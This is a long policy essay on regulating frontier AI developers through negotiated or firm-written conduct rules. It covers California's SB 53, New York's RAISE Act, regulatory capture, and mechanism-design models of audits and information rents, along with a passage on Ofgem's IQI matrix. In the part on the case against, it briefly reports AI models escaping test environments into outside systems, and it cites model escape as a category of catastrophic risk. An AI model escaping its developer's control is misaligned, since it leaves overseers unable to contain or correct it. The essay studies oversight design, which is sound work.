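# Negotiated conduct rules and information asymmetry in regulating frontier AI developers

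## What regulators do not know, and what a negotiated rule is

A negotiated conduct rule sets out how a firm must behave, in terms that a regulator agreed with the firm or drafted with its participation. Regulators have used such rules for decades with electricity companies, telephone networks and polluting industries, often because the firms understood their own operations far better than any official could. Governments now use these rules, or something close to them, with frontier AI developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

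A regulator of frontier AI developers has to decide which tests a developer must run before it releases a model, which safeguards the model needs, and what the company must report to the public. To decide well, it needs to know the test results, how the company trained the model, and how much expense, delay and lost usefulness each safeguard would cause. The developer has nearly all of this information. Economists call this gap between what the regulated firm knows and what the regulator knows an information asymmetry. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, lists training data, training techniques, safety evaluations and capability assessments as things a regulator needs and cannot readily get. Companies keep some of this secret for commercial reasons, and some is know-how that insiders carry in their heads. Thomas adds that even if governments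 had the material, their rigid pay and hiring would make it hard to employ people able to interpret it.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Hidden information is what the firm already knows and can misreport. A developer that has tested whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon knows the result, but the regulator knows only what the developer chooses to tell it. Similarly, if a company says an extra safeguard would delay a release by two months, an official has little evidence for judging whether it is exaggerating. A remedy from economic theory is to offer the firm a menu of contracts under which it does best by reporting truthfully, though this leaves the firm some gain (an information rent).

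Hidden action is effort or care by the firm that the regulator cannot observe. Thomas reports that OpenAI responded to competition by cutting the time it spent on safety testing before release. That cut became public, but it is much harder for outsiders to see how thoroughly the testers worked in the time they had left. Two developers could file identical reports that a model showed no dangerous behaviour, one after weeks of trying to provoke it and the other after an afternoon. Asking the firm about its effort while drafting the rule does not help much, because the effort comes later, so regulators have to rely on inspections, audits and penalties.

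Regulators also lack some facts because nobody yet knows them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are at an early stage. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a case in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the business lost money. Months later, with newer models and better oversight tools, Claude did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system was then tried at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The stakes were trivial, but Anthropic could not have disclosed this result to a regulator beforehand, because it did not yet know it.

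Negotiation can reveal only what a firm already knows. Where the firm is ignorant too, a rule can at most require it to investigate. One of the three kinds of ignorance can also lead to another. A developer that must report bad test results has a reason not to run the test, and if it skips the test without the regulator knowing, nobody learns a fact that the developer would have had to disclose.

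### Who writes the rule

Regulators can involve firms in rule-making to very different degrees. The table runs from the least influence for the firm to the most.

| How the rule comes about | Who writes it | What the regulator does | If the firm breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed after consultation | The regulator, after hearing comments | Decides the content alone | Legal penalty |
| Drafted jointly | Officials, firms and often other groups | Takes part, then adopts or approves the text | Depends on the law behind the text |
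| Proposed and accepted | The firm, sometimes with other parties | Accepts, refuses or asks for changes | Legal penalty |
| Firm-written, binding by law | Each firm, on topics the law lists | Checks that the rule exists and that the firm follows it | Legal penalty |
| Voluntary pledge | The firm | Nothing it can enforce | Loss of reputation |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example of a jointly drafted rule. The undertakings that telephone companies have offered their regulators are examples of rules that a company proposes and a regulator accepts. Pledges have proved fragile in AI. Thomas recounts that by April 2026 Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

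The main AI example of firm-written rules that the law makes binding is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted, adopted key elements of a report by a state working group of experts. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon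 of mass destruction or a model's escape from its developer's control.

The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of the company's own internal use. The company decides what its framework says about each topic. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that a developer sets its own danger threshold and can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework.

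New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies this design and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate is somewhat stricter. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also lets a state office add reporting requirements by regulation, which could include requiring developers to submit their frameworks. That office has opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)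 compares all three.

Under these laws, the company writes its framework alone, so the framework is not strictly negotiated. Any bargaining took place earlier, over the text of the bills.

### The case for writing rules with the firm

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the classic account of firm-written rules in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), developing a proposal Braithwaite had published ten years earlier. Under their scheme, called enforced self-regulation, the state requires each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. Outside groups can comment on the rules before the agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. A compliance unit inside the company does most of the inspecting and must tell the agency if managers overrule it. Government inspectors audit the unit, and a breach of the company's own rules is a breach of the law. American coal mining already worked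 partly this way. Each mine operator wrote a plan for holding up its mine's roof and had to follow the plan once the federal inspectorate approved it.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected several benefits from having companies write their own rules. A company could fit the rules to its own hazards and revise them when its technology changed, without waiting for an industry-wide code. Managers would also be more committed to rules they had written than to rules imposed from outside, though this last claim rested more on argument than on measurement.

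SB 53 keeps much of this scheme but lets a framework take effect without an official agreeing that it is strict enough. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement as a way out of what they call an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench policies that do not work, and one that waits leaves society exposed. So the law leaves companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies the means to check. On this view, a framework is partly a way to find out what a later, firmer rule should contain. The American Enterprise Institute's study also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

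Thomas would go further and let the industry write binding rules collectively. His model is FINRA, the body that brokers in the United States must join to trade securities. FINRA writes the rules of conduct, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, can approve, reject or change them. Minor amendments take effect on publication, though the Commission can reverse them within 60 days. Larger revisions often take a few months. Rules that each firm writes for itself cannot stop developers from undercutting each other on safety, but Thomas argues that compulsory membership would, because every developer would face the same standard.

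### The case against

Ayres and Braithwaite recognized the main objection themselves, which is that companies may write rules that help them escape the spirit of the law. A firm that helps draft a rule chooses which facts to disclose, so it can emphasize expensive safeguards and leave out cheap ones. Even after the rule is in place, SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, complains that present disclosures are mostly the developers' own work and that companies' risk reports consistently understate the threats. Moses offers no figures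 for this, but outside reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI now provide some evidence.

Firms can also bargain for a weaker standard. How much they can weaken it depends on the fallback if the two sides do not agree, such as a hearing, an investigation or a rule that the regulator imposes. Gardhouse and colleagues fear that in the EU, the discretion left to AI companies and the industry's role in setting technical standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision).

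California's governor, Gavin Newsom, put the objection bluntly in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), where he accused the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The state report he released with that statement on 18 November 2026 recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. It also calls for compulsory independent testing and a power to order a model's shutdown in an emergency. These are recommendations, and SB 53 remains the law. Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a stricter bill, parts of which he revived by executive order in September 2026, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported.

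In between, AI models broke out of test environments and into outside systems in a series of incidents. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law did not cover the OpenAI hack, one of the first of these incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, regards the omission as a mistake.

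Much of the disagreement depends on whether regulators are better placed to judge the adequacy of a company's practices than to write detailed rules themselves, as Schuett and colleagues openly assume. If they are, a regulator can let the firm draft rules and reject the weak ones. But judging adequacy also takes information. An agency that cannot tell what a safeguard costs or how well it works may be as likely to approve a poor rule as to write one. Schuett and colleagues therefore also recommend close oversight and urgently building expertise in government, and they concede that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions fail.

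### Regulatory capture and how to show it

Critics often say that negotiated rules are a product of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Industries want things that only the state can grant, such as subsidies and barriers against new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. A few firms with a great deal at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each stand to lose a little. Stigler concluded that regulation generally serves the industry, which has often sought it. His evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances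 and so faced less competition from trucks.

Stigler's theory makes capture easy to suspect and, in a given case, hard to rule out, since almost any rule that a firm can live with looks like confirmation. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), objected that scholars had diagnosed it far too freely. A rule may suit an industry and the public at once. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

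1. State what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute.
2. Show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule that is still worth having. Later sections apply this distinction to the negotiated rules in each industry.

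The evidence on the two state AI laws is incomplete. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, trading away safety and liability provisions. A California State Assembly committee analysis confirms that the bill changed "to address opposition concerns". It remains unclear whether the public interest required the dropped provisions, or whether the burdens of some of them would have outweighed their benefits.

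The *Guide to the RAISE Act*, which describes New York's bill before the governor signed it, gives maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times what the amended act allows. The law firm A&O Shearman noted reports that lawmakers had agreed to changes at the governor's request. Those reports do not establish that the lower fines were her idea, or that any developer asked her for them. Without such a link, the lower fines show only that the penalty was weakened, and Carpenter and Moss require more evidence than that for capture.

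## How a regulator can get a firm to reveal what it knows

In the late 1970s economists began to work out how a regulator should deal with a firm that knows its own costs better than the regulator does. They came to rely on mechanism design, the study of how to set rules that produce the result the designer wants even when people pursue their own interests using information only they have. Most of the firms in this literature are monopolies such as electricity and telephone companies, and the unknown is usually the cost of serving customers. For a frontier AI developer, the unknown could be the cost of a safeguard or a round of tests.

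### An example with two kinds of developer

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities, and each unit of testing is worth $12 million to the public. In millions of dollars, q units are worth 12q and cost the developer cq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The number c is 1 for a low-cost developer, perhaps one that already has good testing tools, and 2 for a high-cost developer. The developer knows its c, but the regulator knows only that the two values are equally likely. The regulator can compensate the developer for testing with money or with equally valuable relief from other obligations.

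A regulator that knew c would buy testing until the cost of the next unit, about cq, reached its value of 12. It would buy 12 units from the low-cost developer, at a total cost of 72 (12²/2), or 6 units from the high-cost one, at a total cost of 36 (2 × 6²/2). If it paid exactly the cost, it would net 144 − 72 = 72 with the low-cost developer or 72 − 36 = 36 with the high-cost one, an average of 54.

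If the regulator does not know c, it might offer both deals and let the developer choose. The high-cost developer would take 6 units for 36, since 12 units would cost it 144 and earn it only 72. The low-cost developer would take the same deal. Six units cost it only 18, so it gains 18 by posing as high-cost, but it would gain nothing from the 12-unit deal meant for it. The regulator gets 6 units for 36 either way and nets 36.

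The regulator does better by paying the low-cost developer not to pose as a high-cost one. If it raises the payment for 12 units from 72 to 90, the low-cost developer gains 18, called an information rent, from either deal and has no reason to lie. The regulator then nets 54 from a low-cost developer and 36 from a high-cost one, or 45 on average.

The regulator can shrink this rent by making the high-cost deal smaller. Let h be the number of units in that deal. The payment has to cover the high-cost developer's cost, which is h². A low-cost developer could do the same work for h²/2, so it would gain h²/2 by posing, and its own deal has to leave it at least that much. The regulator's average net gain is therefore

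½(144 − 72 − h²/2) + ½(12h − h²) = 36 + 6h − ¾h².

The regulator's net benefit is largest on average at h = 4, where it is 48. The high-cost developer does 4 units for 16, and the low-cost developer does 12 units for 72 plus a rent of 8. Compared with the 6-unit deal, the regulator loses 4 when the developer is high-cost (32 instead of 36) and saves 10 in rent when it is low-cost.

| What the regulator offers | Low-cost developer takes | High-cost developer takes | Low-cost developer gains | Regulator nets on average |
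|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right deal, knowing c | 12 units for 72 | 6 units for 36 | 0 | 54 |
| Both of those deals, not knowing c | 6 units for 36 | 6 units for 36 | 18 | 36 |
| Only 12 units for 72 | 12 units for 72 | Nothing | 0 | 36 |
| The same quantities, with the rent paid | 12 units for 90 | 6 units for 36 | 18 | 45 |
| The best menu | 12 units for 80 | 4 units for 16 | 8 | 48 |

Every workable menu meets two conditions. The participation constraint requires that each type of developer do at least as well by accepting its deal as by walking away. The truth-telling constraint, which economists also call incentive compatibility, requires that each type do at least as well with its own deal as with the other type's. In this example, the regulator has to pay for the high-cost developer's participation and the low-cost developer's honesty. The high-cost developer would not pose as low-cost,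 because it would lose 64 on the low-cost deal of 12 units for 80.

No other procedure would get the regulator more than 48, because of a result called the revelation principle. Under any arrangement, including one with hearings, offers and counter-offers, each type of developer will do what suits it best and end up with some quantity and some payment. The regulator could instead ask the developer for its type and assign it the same quantity and payment directly. The developer would have no reason to lie, since it was already getting the best it could. So the regulator can achieve with a menu whatever it could achieve by negotiating. The principle assumes that the regulator keeps to the terms it announced.

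### From one price for everyone to a menu

In an early paper on the problem, "A Decentralized Method for Utility Regulation" (1979), Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat proposed letting the firm choose its own price and paying it a subsidy equal to what consumers gained. In the testing example, the regulator would pay the full 12 for every unit. A low-cost developer would do 12 units and a high-cost one 6, as if the regulator had known c, but the developer would keep the entire gain of 72 or 36. The regulator could recover some of this by charging a flat fee, but a fee above 36 would drive the high-cost developer away, so the regulator would again net 36.

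Giving the firm everything is acceptable only to a regulator that values a dollar of the firm's profit as much as a dollar in consumers' hands. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, dropped that assumption and worked out the best policy, in which the price and the subsidy both depend on the cost that the firm reports. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a version with two possible costs per unit of output, c_L and c_H. A firm that reports the low cost charges exactly that, and a firm that reports the high cost charges

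p_H = c_H + [φ/(1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × (c_H − c_L),

where φ is the probability that the firm is low-cost and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the regulator gives to profit. The higher price reduces sales by the high-cost firm, and so reduces what a low-cost firm could gain by imitating it. The cut from 6 units to 4 in the testing example does the same job. In both cases the inefficiency falls on the high-cost firm and grows as the low-cost type becomes more likely.

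Baron and Myerson took the firm's costs as given. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) lets the firm reduce them through effort that the regulator cannot see. The regulator observes the final cost but cannot tell whether a high cost comes from a hard task or low effort, so it faces both hidden information and hidden action. The best menu of contracts has a simple form. The firm announces its expected cost and receives a fixed sum plus a share of any overrun. The most efficient firm gets a share of zero, which is a fixed-price contract, so it keeps every dollar it saves. Less efficient firms get partial reimbursement, which weakens their incentive to cut costs but makes imitating them less attractive to an efficient firm.

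The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, cites evidence that fits the model. American telephone companies under price caps, which work much like fixed-price contracts, on average charged less and reported higher profits than those whose prices followed their costs. But efficient companies may have chosen price caps, which would explain some of the difference.

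To design the optimal menu, a regulator has to know how likely each type of firm is, but a simpler menu may be good enough. William Rogerson showed in 2003 that, under certain assumptions about costs, a choice between a fixed-price contract and a full-reimbursement contract captures at least three quarters of the gain from the optimal menu. Some American regulators have offered this choice, and Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, later tried a more elaborate menu for electricity networks.

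A negotiation can also work like an informal menu. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a firm expecting low costs will argue for a fixed price and a firm expecting high costs will argue for reimbursement, so the regulator can learn about a firm's costs from what it asks for. This is the best theoretical case for negotiating conduct rules, but it depends on the regulator having something to trade, because a developer that can get lighter rules without giving anything up will ask for them whatever its costs are.

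In most of these models, the regulator also makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Armstrong and Sappington say economists assume this more for convenience than for realism. If the low-cost developer could make the final offer instead, it would ask for 144 for its 12 units and leave the public nothing.

### The rent as the stake in capture

If an official learns that the developer is low-cost and reports it, the government buys 12 units for 72. If the official keeps quiet, the developer picks from the menu and receives 80. The developer would therefore pay the official up to 8, the amount of its information rent, to keep quiet.

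*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) presents a theory of regulatory capture. In its model, an agency sometimes finds hard evidence of a firm's costs, and Congress, which sets the policy, relies on the agency to pass that evidence on. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can claim to have found none. The firm doesn't mind the agency reporting that its costs are high, so it only has reason to want evidence of low costs suppressed. It can reward the agency for this without a bribe. The paper lists future jobs in the industry, personal relationships, restraint in criticising the agency, and campaign contributions to politicians who have influence over the agency.

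Congress can reward officials for reporting low costs, or it can make silence less valuable by reducing the rent. Suppose that the official finds proof half the time when the developer is low-cost, and that a favour worth 1 to the official costs the developer 2. With an honest official, the best high-cost deal would be 4.8 units, leaving a rent of 11.5 to a low-cost developer that escapes detection, and the government would net 50.4. If the official might accept a favour to stay silent, Congress uses both methods. It has to offer a reward of half the rent, and the best high-cost deal falls to about 4.4 units, which reduces the rent to 9.5. The government then nets 49.1, compared with 48 if it had no official.

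So the threat of capture hurts the developer if the government anticipates it. It also produces rules that look timid. The abstract of *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) lists weaker incentives for the firm and smaller stakes for interest groups among the effects of this threat. An outsider might blame the weak incentives on capture when they were a defence against it.

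The model assumes that Congress wants only the public good, which the 1988 paper calls "clearly an oversimplification". It also leaves out officials who come to share a company's view of its own risks without hiding any evidence. But it does show where to look for capture, which is wherever an official's silence would save a company a lot of money.

### The ratchet effect

The best menu works only if the regulator does not later use what it learned against the firm. Suppose the same decision comes up again next year. If a developer takes 12 units for 80 this year, it shows that it is low-cost, so the regulator can offer it 72 next year and leave it no gain. If it takes 4 units for 16, it looks high-cost, so the regulator will offer it the efficient 6 units for 36. A low-cost developer therefore gains 8 this year under either choice, but next year it gains 18 if it hid its type and nothing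 if it revealed it.

Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term familiar from central planning, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one. The regulator can still get the developer to reveal the truth by paying 98 for the first year's 12 units, which covers the 18 that the developer will forgo. Over two years the regulator would then net 93 on average, compared with 96 if it could commit to using the same menu twice.

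This stops working over a longer period. With four later years, the first payment would have to be 72 + 8 + (4 × 18) = 152. Twelve units cost a high-cost developer 144, so it would pose as low-cost, gain 8 and refuse every later deal. Laffont and Tirole called this strategy "take the money and run". They also proved that no first-year scheme gets every type of firm to reveal its cost if that cost can lie anywhere in a range and the regulator can make no promises about the future.

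A binding contract only partly solves the problem if both sides can agree to change it. Once a developer has chosen the 4-unit deal, the regulator believes it is high-cost, and both sides can gain by moving to 6 units. A low-cost developer that foresees this revision has more reason to pose as high-cost. Negotiated conduct rules are especially vulnerable to this problem because the parties usually keep talking after the rule takes effect.

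Regulators have sometimes handled the ratchet effect by deliberately waiting several years between reviews of a price cap. The firm keeps its savings in the meantime, so it has a reason to find them. This remedy suits AI poorly, because a regulator that waited years between reviews would miss several generations of models. And if governments use firm-written frameworks to learn what a firmer rule should contain, as the Carnegie Endowment report suggests, a developer has a reason not to show that a demanding safeguard costs little.

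### Audits and self-reports

An audit can replace some or all of the rent. David Baron and David Besanko analysed this in "Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing" (1984). The regulator audits only firms that claim high costs, since no firm gains by claiming low ones. Suppose the regulator in the example goes back to offering 12 units for 72 and 6 for 36. A low-cost developer would gain 18 by lying, so a fine of 36 deters it if the regulator audits half of all high-cost claims and audits always find the truth. Half of developers make such claims, so the regulator audits a quarter of all cases. The regulator does better than the 48 it gets from the best menu if each audit costs less than 24.

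Even a poor audit can deter firms from lying about their costs if the penalties are large enough. Suppose an audit identifies a developer's type correctly only 60 per cent of the time. The regulator could pay a self-declared high-cost developer 72 if the audit agrees and charge it 18 if the audit disagrees. A truly high-cost developer would receive 36 on average (0.6 × 72 − 0.4 × 18), which covers its cost. A low-cost one would receive 18 on average, which leaves it no gain from lying. But in two cases out of five, an honest high-cost developer would lose 54 (the 36 it spent on testing plus the charge of 18). Few firms would accept that gamble, and a small one might go bankrupt. Armstrong and Sappington explain that low-cost firms earn rents again when the law caps penalties or firms fear the risk.

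Another problem with audits is that if they deter every lie, the regulator will find only true claims and be tempted to stop auditing to save money. If it does, developers that notice will start to lie again.

A regulator can sometimes use competitors' reports in place of an auditor. If two developers have similar testing costs, what one reports is evidence about the other's costs. This is less useful when there are only a handful of developers, since they could agree on what to report.

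Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell added self-reporting in "Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior" (1994). Suppose the fine for skipping a required test is 100 and inspectors catch one offender in five, so an offender expects to pay 20. If the law lets offenders confess and pay slightly less than 20, they will. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much, and inspectors no longer spend time on those who confess. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine. However, the discount has to match the chance of being caught. A fine of 5 for those who confess would make skipping the test much cheaper, and if inspectors never checked firms that stayed silent, no firm would confess unless the fine were waived entirely.

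### Why a developer might prefer not to know

So far the developer has already known the relevant fact, but it has to decide whether to obtain safety test results. Suppose a test costs 2 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a danger, and that the developer would have to disclose the danger and delay its release at a cost of 40. Testing then costs the developer an average of 2 + (0.1 × 40) = 6. If it can release the model untested and would not have to pay for the harm, it saves 6 on average by not testing.

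In "Quality Testing and Disclosure" (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite found that requiring sellers to disclose test results can discourage testing. In their model, a seller can test a product before selling it. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and is hiding a bad result, so the seller has reason to test and publish. When the law makes sellers disclose any results they have, buyers take silence to mean only that the seller did not test, so the seller may choose not to test.

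Disclosure duties can still be a good idea. In "Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale" (1994), Shavell showed that sellers who are allowed to hide bad results have too much reason to look for information, since they can publish only the good results. A duty to disclose corrects this, and a seller still has a reason to test when knowing about a fault would help it make the product more valuable. AI developers under such a duty therefore have more reason to look for faults that annoy customers than for dangers to outsiders, such as a model's ability to help with a weapon.

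The regulator can restore the developer's motive to test by treating an untested model as dangerous. In the example, the developer would then be certain to face a delay costing 40 if it did not test, compared with an average cost of 6 if it did. But a superficial test that cost 1 and found nothing would be cheaper still, so the regulator also has to specify how thorough the test must be or have someone else run it.

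### Payments, penalties and unknown risks

These models only partly fit AI safety. One reason is that a safety regulator usually has no money to offer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that real regulators can rarely tax or subsidise the firms they oversee. If a menu offered only different amounts of testing, with no payments attached, both types of developer would choose the least testing and the regulator would learn nothing.

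The regulator could instead order every developer to do the same amount at its own expense. In the example, the best order is 8 units, which are worth 96 and cost the developer 32 or 64. The public and the developer together gain 48 on average, compared with 52 under the best menu (counting the developer's rent) and 54 with full knowledge. A high-cost developer would withdraw if its model were worth less than 64 to it. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied the equivalent problem for monopoly prices. They found that a plain price cap is the best policy under some conditions, and that under others the best rule is so tight that the highest-cost firms drop out.

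A regulator can offer relief from other obligations instead of money if it can impose a rule on developers that decline the offer. Suppose the law requires 6 units of testing from everyone, but lets any developer choose 12 units in exchange for relief worth 54. For a low-cost developer, the 6 units cost 18 and the 12 units cost 72 − 54 = 18 after relief, so it is just willing to do more. For a high-cost developer, the net costs are 36 and 90, so it stays with 6. Their choices again reveal their costs, and each does the same amount of testing as it would if the regulator knew those costs. The regulator no longer has to pay developers to take part, because the 6 units are mandatory. If they weren't, a developer would decline both options and do no testing.

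Penalties are a bigger problem. A fine deters only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance of being caught. If skipping a round of tests saved a developer $20 million and inspectors would notice one time in ten, the fine would have to be over $200 million, far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Liability for the harm does not solve this, because a catastrophe could cost more than the company could pay.

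When harms are rare, a regulator also learns little from accident records about which developers are careful. Suppose one developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The probability of a clean record after ten years would be 99 per cent for the riskier developer and 99.9 per cent for the safer one. A regulator that waited for accidents could not tell them apart, so it has to judge their precautions, which are harder to observe.

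Strong incentives to cut costs can make this worse. Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, examine a firm that could do large damage to third parties. Its regulator wants both low costs and investment in prevention, which can conflict. Laffont and Tirole had found a similar conflict when buyers cannot see a product's quality before they purchase, because a fixed price encourages the firm to save money by lowering quality. A fixed payment per safety test would likewise encourage quick, shallow tests unless the regulator could check their quality.

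Finally, the developer may not know its own type, which can help the regulator. If the developer in the example signed before learning whether c was 1 or 2, the regulator could charge it 54 in advance and then pay it 12 per unit of testing. The developer would gain 18 if its costs proved low and lose 18 if they proved high, so it would break even on average and the regulator would net the full 54. Agreeing on rules before the developer learns its type can therefore avoid the information rent, as long as the developer cannot back out if its costs prove high. But if nobody knows how dangerous the model is, the regulator cannot work out what a unit of testing is worth, so it cannot set these terms.

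### When a rule can keep unsafe providers out

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply mechanism design to AI. They ask when a regulator that can only observe a model's behaviour can get every non-compliant provider to stay out of the market without losing any compliant one. In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence caps the provider's earnings at a level that depends on how its model performs on test data, so the provider is in effect betting on its own model. A compliant provider should be able to find a licence that lets it earn back more than the fee on average, and a non-compliant one should not.

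They prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant behaviours is closed and convex. The set is closed if it includes its own boundary, and convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

Convexity is needed because a provider that switches at random between two models earns, on average, the average of what each model would earn under the same licence. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 90 per cent of dangerous requests about biology and the same share of those about hacking. Model A refuses 100 per cent of the biology requests and 82 per cent of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 91 per cent of both kinds and passes, without having improved either model. If every licence loses money for A and for B, every licence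 also loses money for the mixture, and the regulator shuts out a provider that meets the rule. If some licence is profitable for the mixture, it must be profitable for A or B, and the regulator lets in a provider that breaks the rule.

Checklists usually have this flaw, because a model that fails any one item is non-compliant. This matters for frontier AI, where rules tend to cover several dangers. Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the flaw. The regulator can forbid every mixture of the forbidden behaviours as well as the behaviours themselves, which keeps out all the bad providers but also some good ones. Or it can replace the checklist with a single weighted average, which is enforceable but lets a strong result on one danger make up for a weak result on another. That could be unwise when the weak result is on a danger such as help with biological weapons.

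In one of the experiments testing this idea, an image classifier had to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the picture's background. The entry fee was 15, and a licence could pay at most 250. As test images accumulated, the licence value for a model trained not to rely on the background rose to the maximum, while a model that did rely on it never earned back its fee.

A dangerous ability that appears once in a million uses would be much harder to price this way, because an affordable sample of tests would probably miss it. The scheme also relies on providers acting rationally, and its basic entry rule covers providers that are certain how their own models behave. A developer that wrongly believed its model was safe would pay the fee and enter.

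## Ofgem's attempt to make energy networks reveal their costs

Ofgem put a menu of contracts into practice in 2004. It regulates the companies that own Great Britain's gas pipes and electricity wires, each a monopoly in its own area. Every few years it sets a price control, which fixes how much each company may collect from customers and includes an allowance for investment. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps a share of the difference, and one that spends more bears a share of the excess. This rewards companies for saving money, but also for exaggerating beforehand how much they will need.

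In the review that ended in 2004, the fourteen local electricity networks together asked for about 50 per cent more than they were then spending. In its proposals that June, Ofgem (2004) explained that when a company justified its forecast poorly, later underspending was more likely to reflect a bad forecast than greater efficiency. Ofgem therefore proposed a "sliding scale mechanism", which it later called the Information Quality Incentive (IQI).

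### How the matrix worked

The engineering consultants PB Power estimated how much each company needed to invest between 2005 and 2010. Ofgem divided each company's own forecast by this benchmark and used the ratio to set the company's allowance, its share of any underspend or overspend, and an extra payment. The table shows part of the matrix from Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004), in millions of pounds, for a company with a benchmark of £100 million.

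| | Forecasts 100 | Forecasts 110 | Forecasts 120 | Forecasts 130 | Forecasts 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 105 | 107.5 | 110 | 112.5 | 115 |
| Company's share | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Extra payment | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Total reward if it spends 100 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Total reward if it spends 110 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Total reward if it spends 120 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −3.4 |
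| Total reward if it spends 130 | −7.5 | −6.2 | −5.4 | −5.1 | −5.4 |

A company that expects to spend £100 million ends up £0.9 million worse off if it forecasts £120 million instead. With the accurate forecast, its allowance is £105 million. It underspends by £5 million, keeps 40 per cent of that (£2 million) and receives an extra £2.5 million, making £4.5 million. With the exaggerated forecast, its allowance rises to £110 million and it underspends by £10 million, but it keeps only 30 per cent of that (£3 million) and receives an extra £0.6 million, making £3.6 million.

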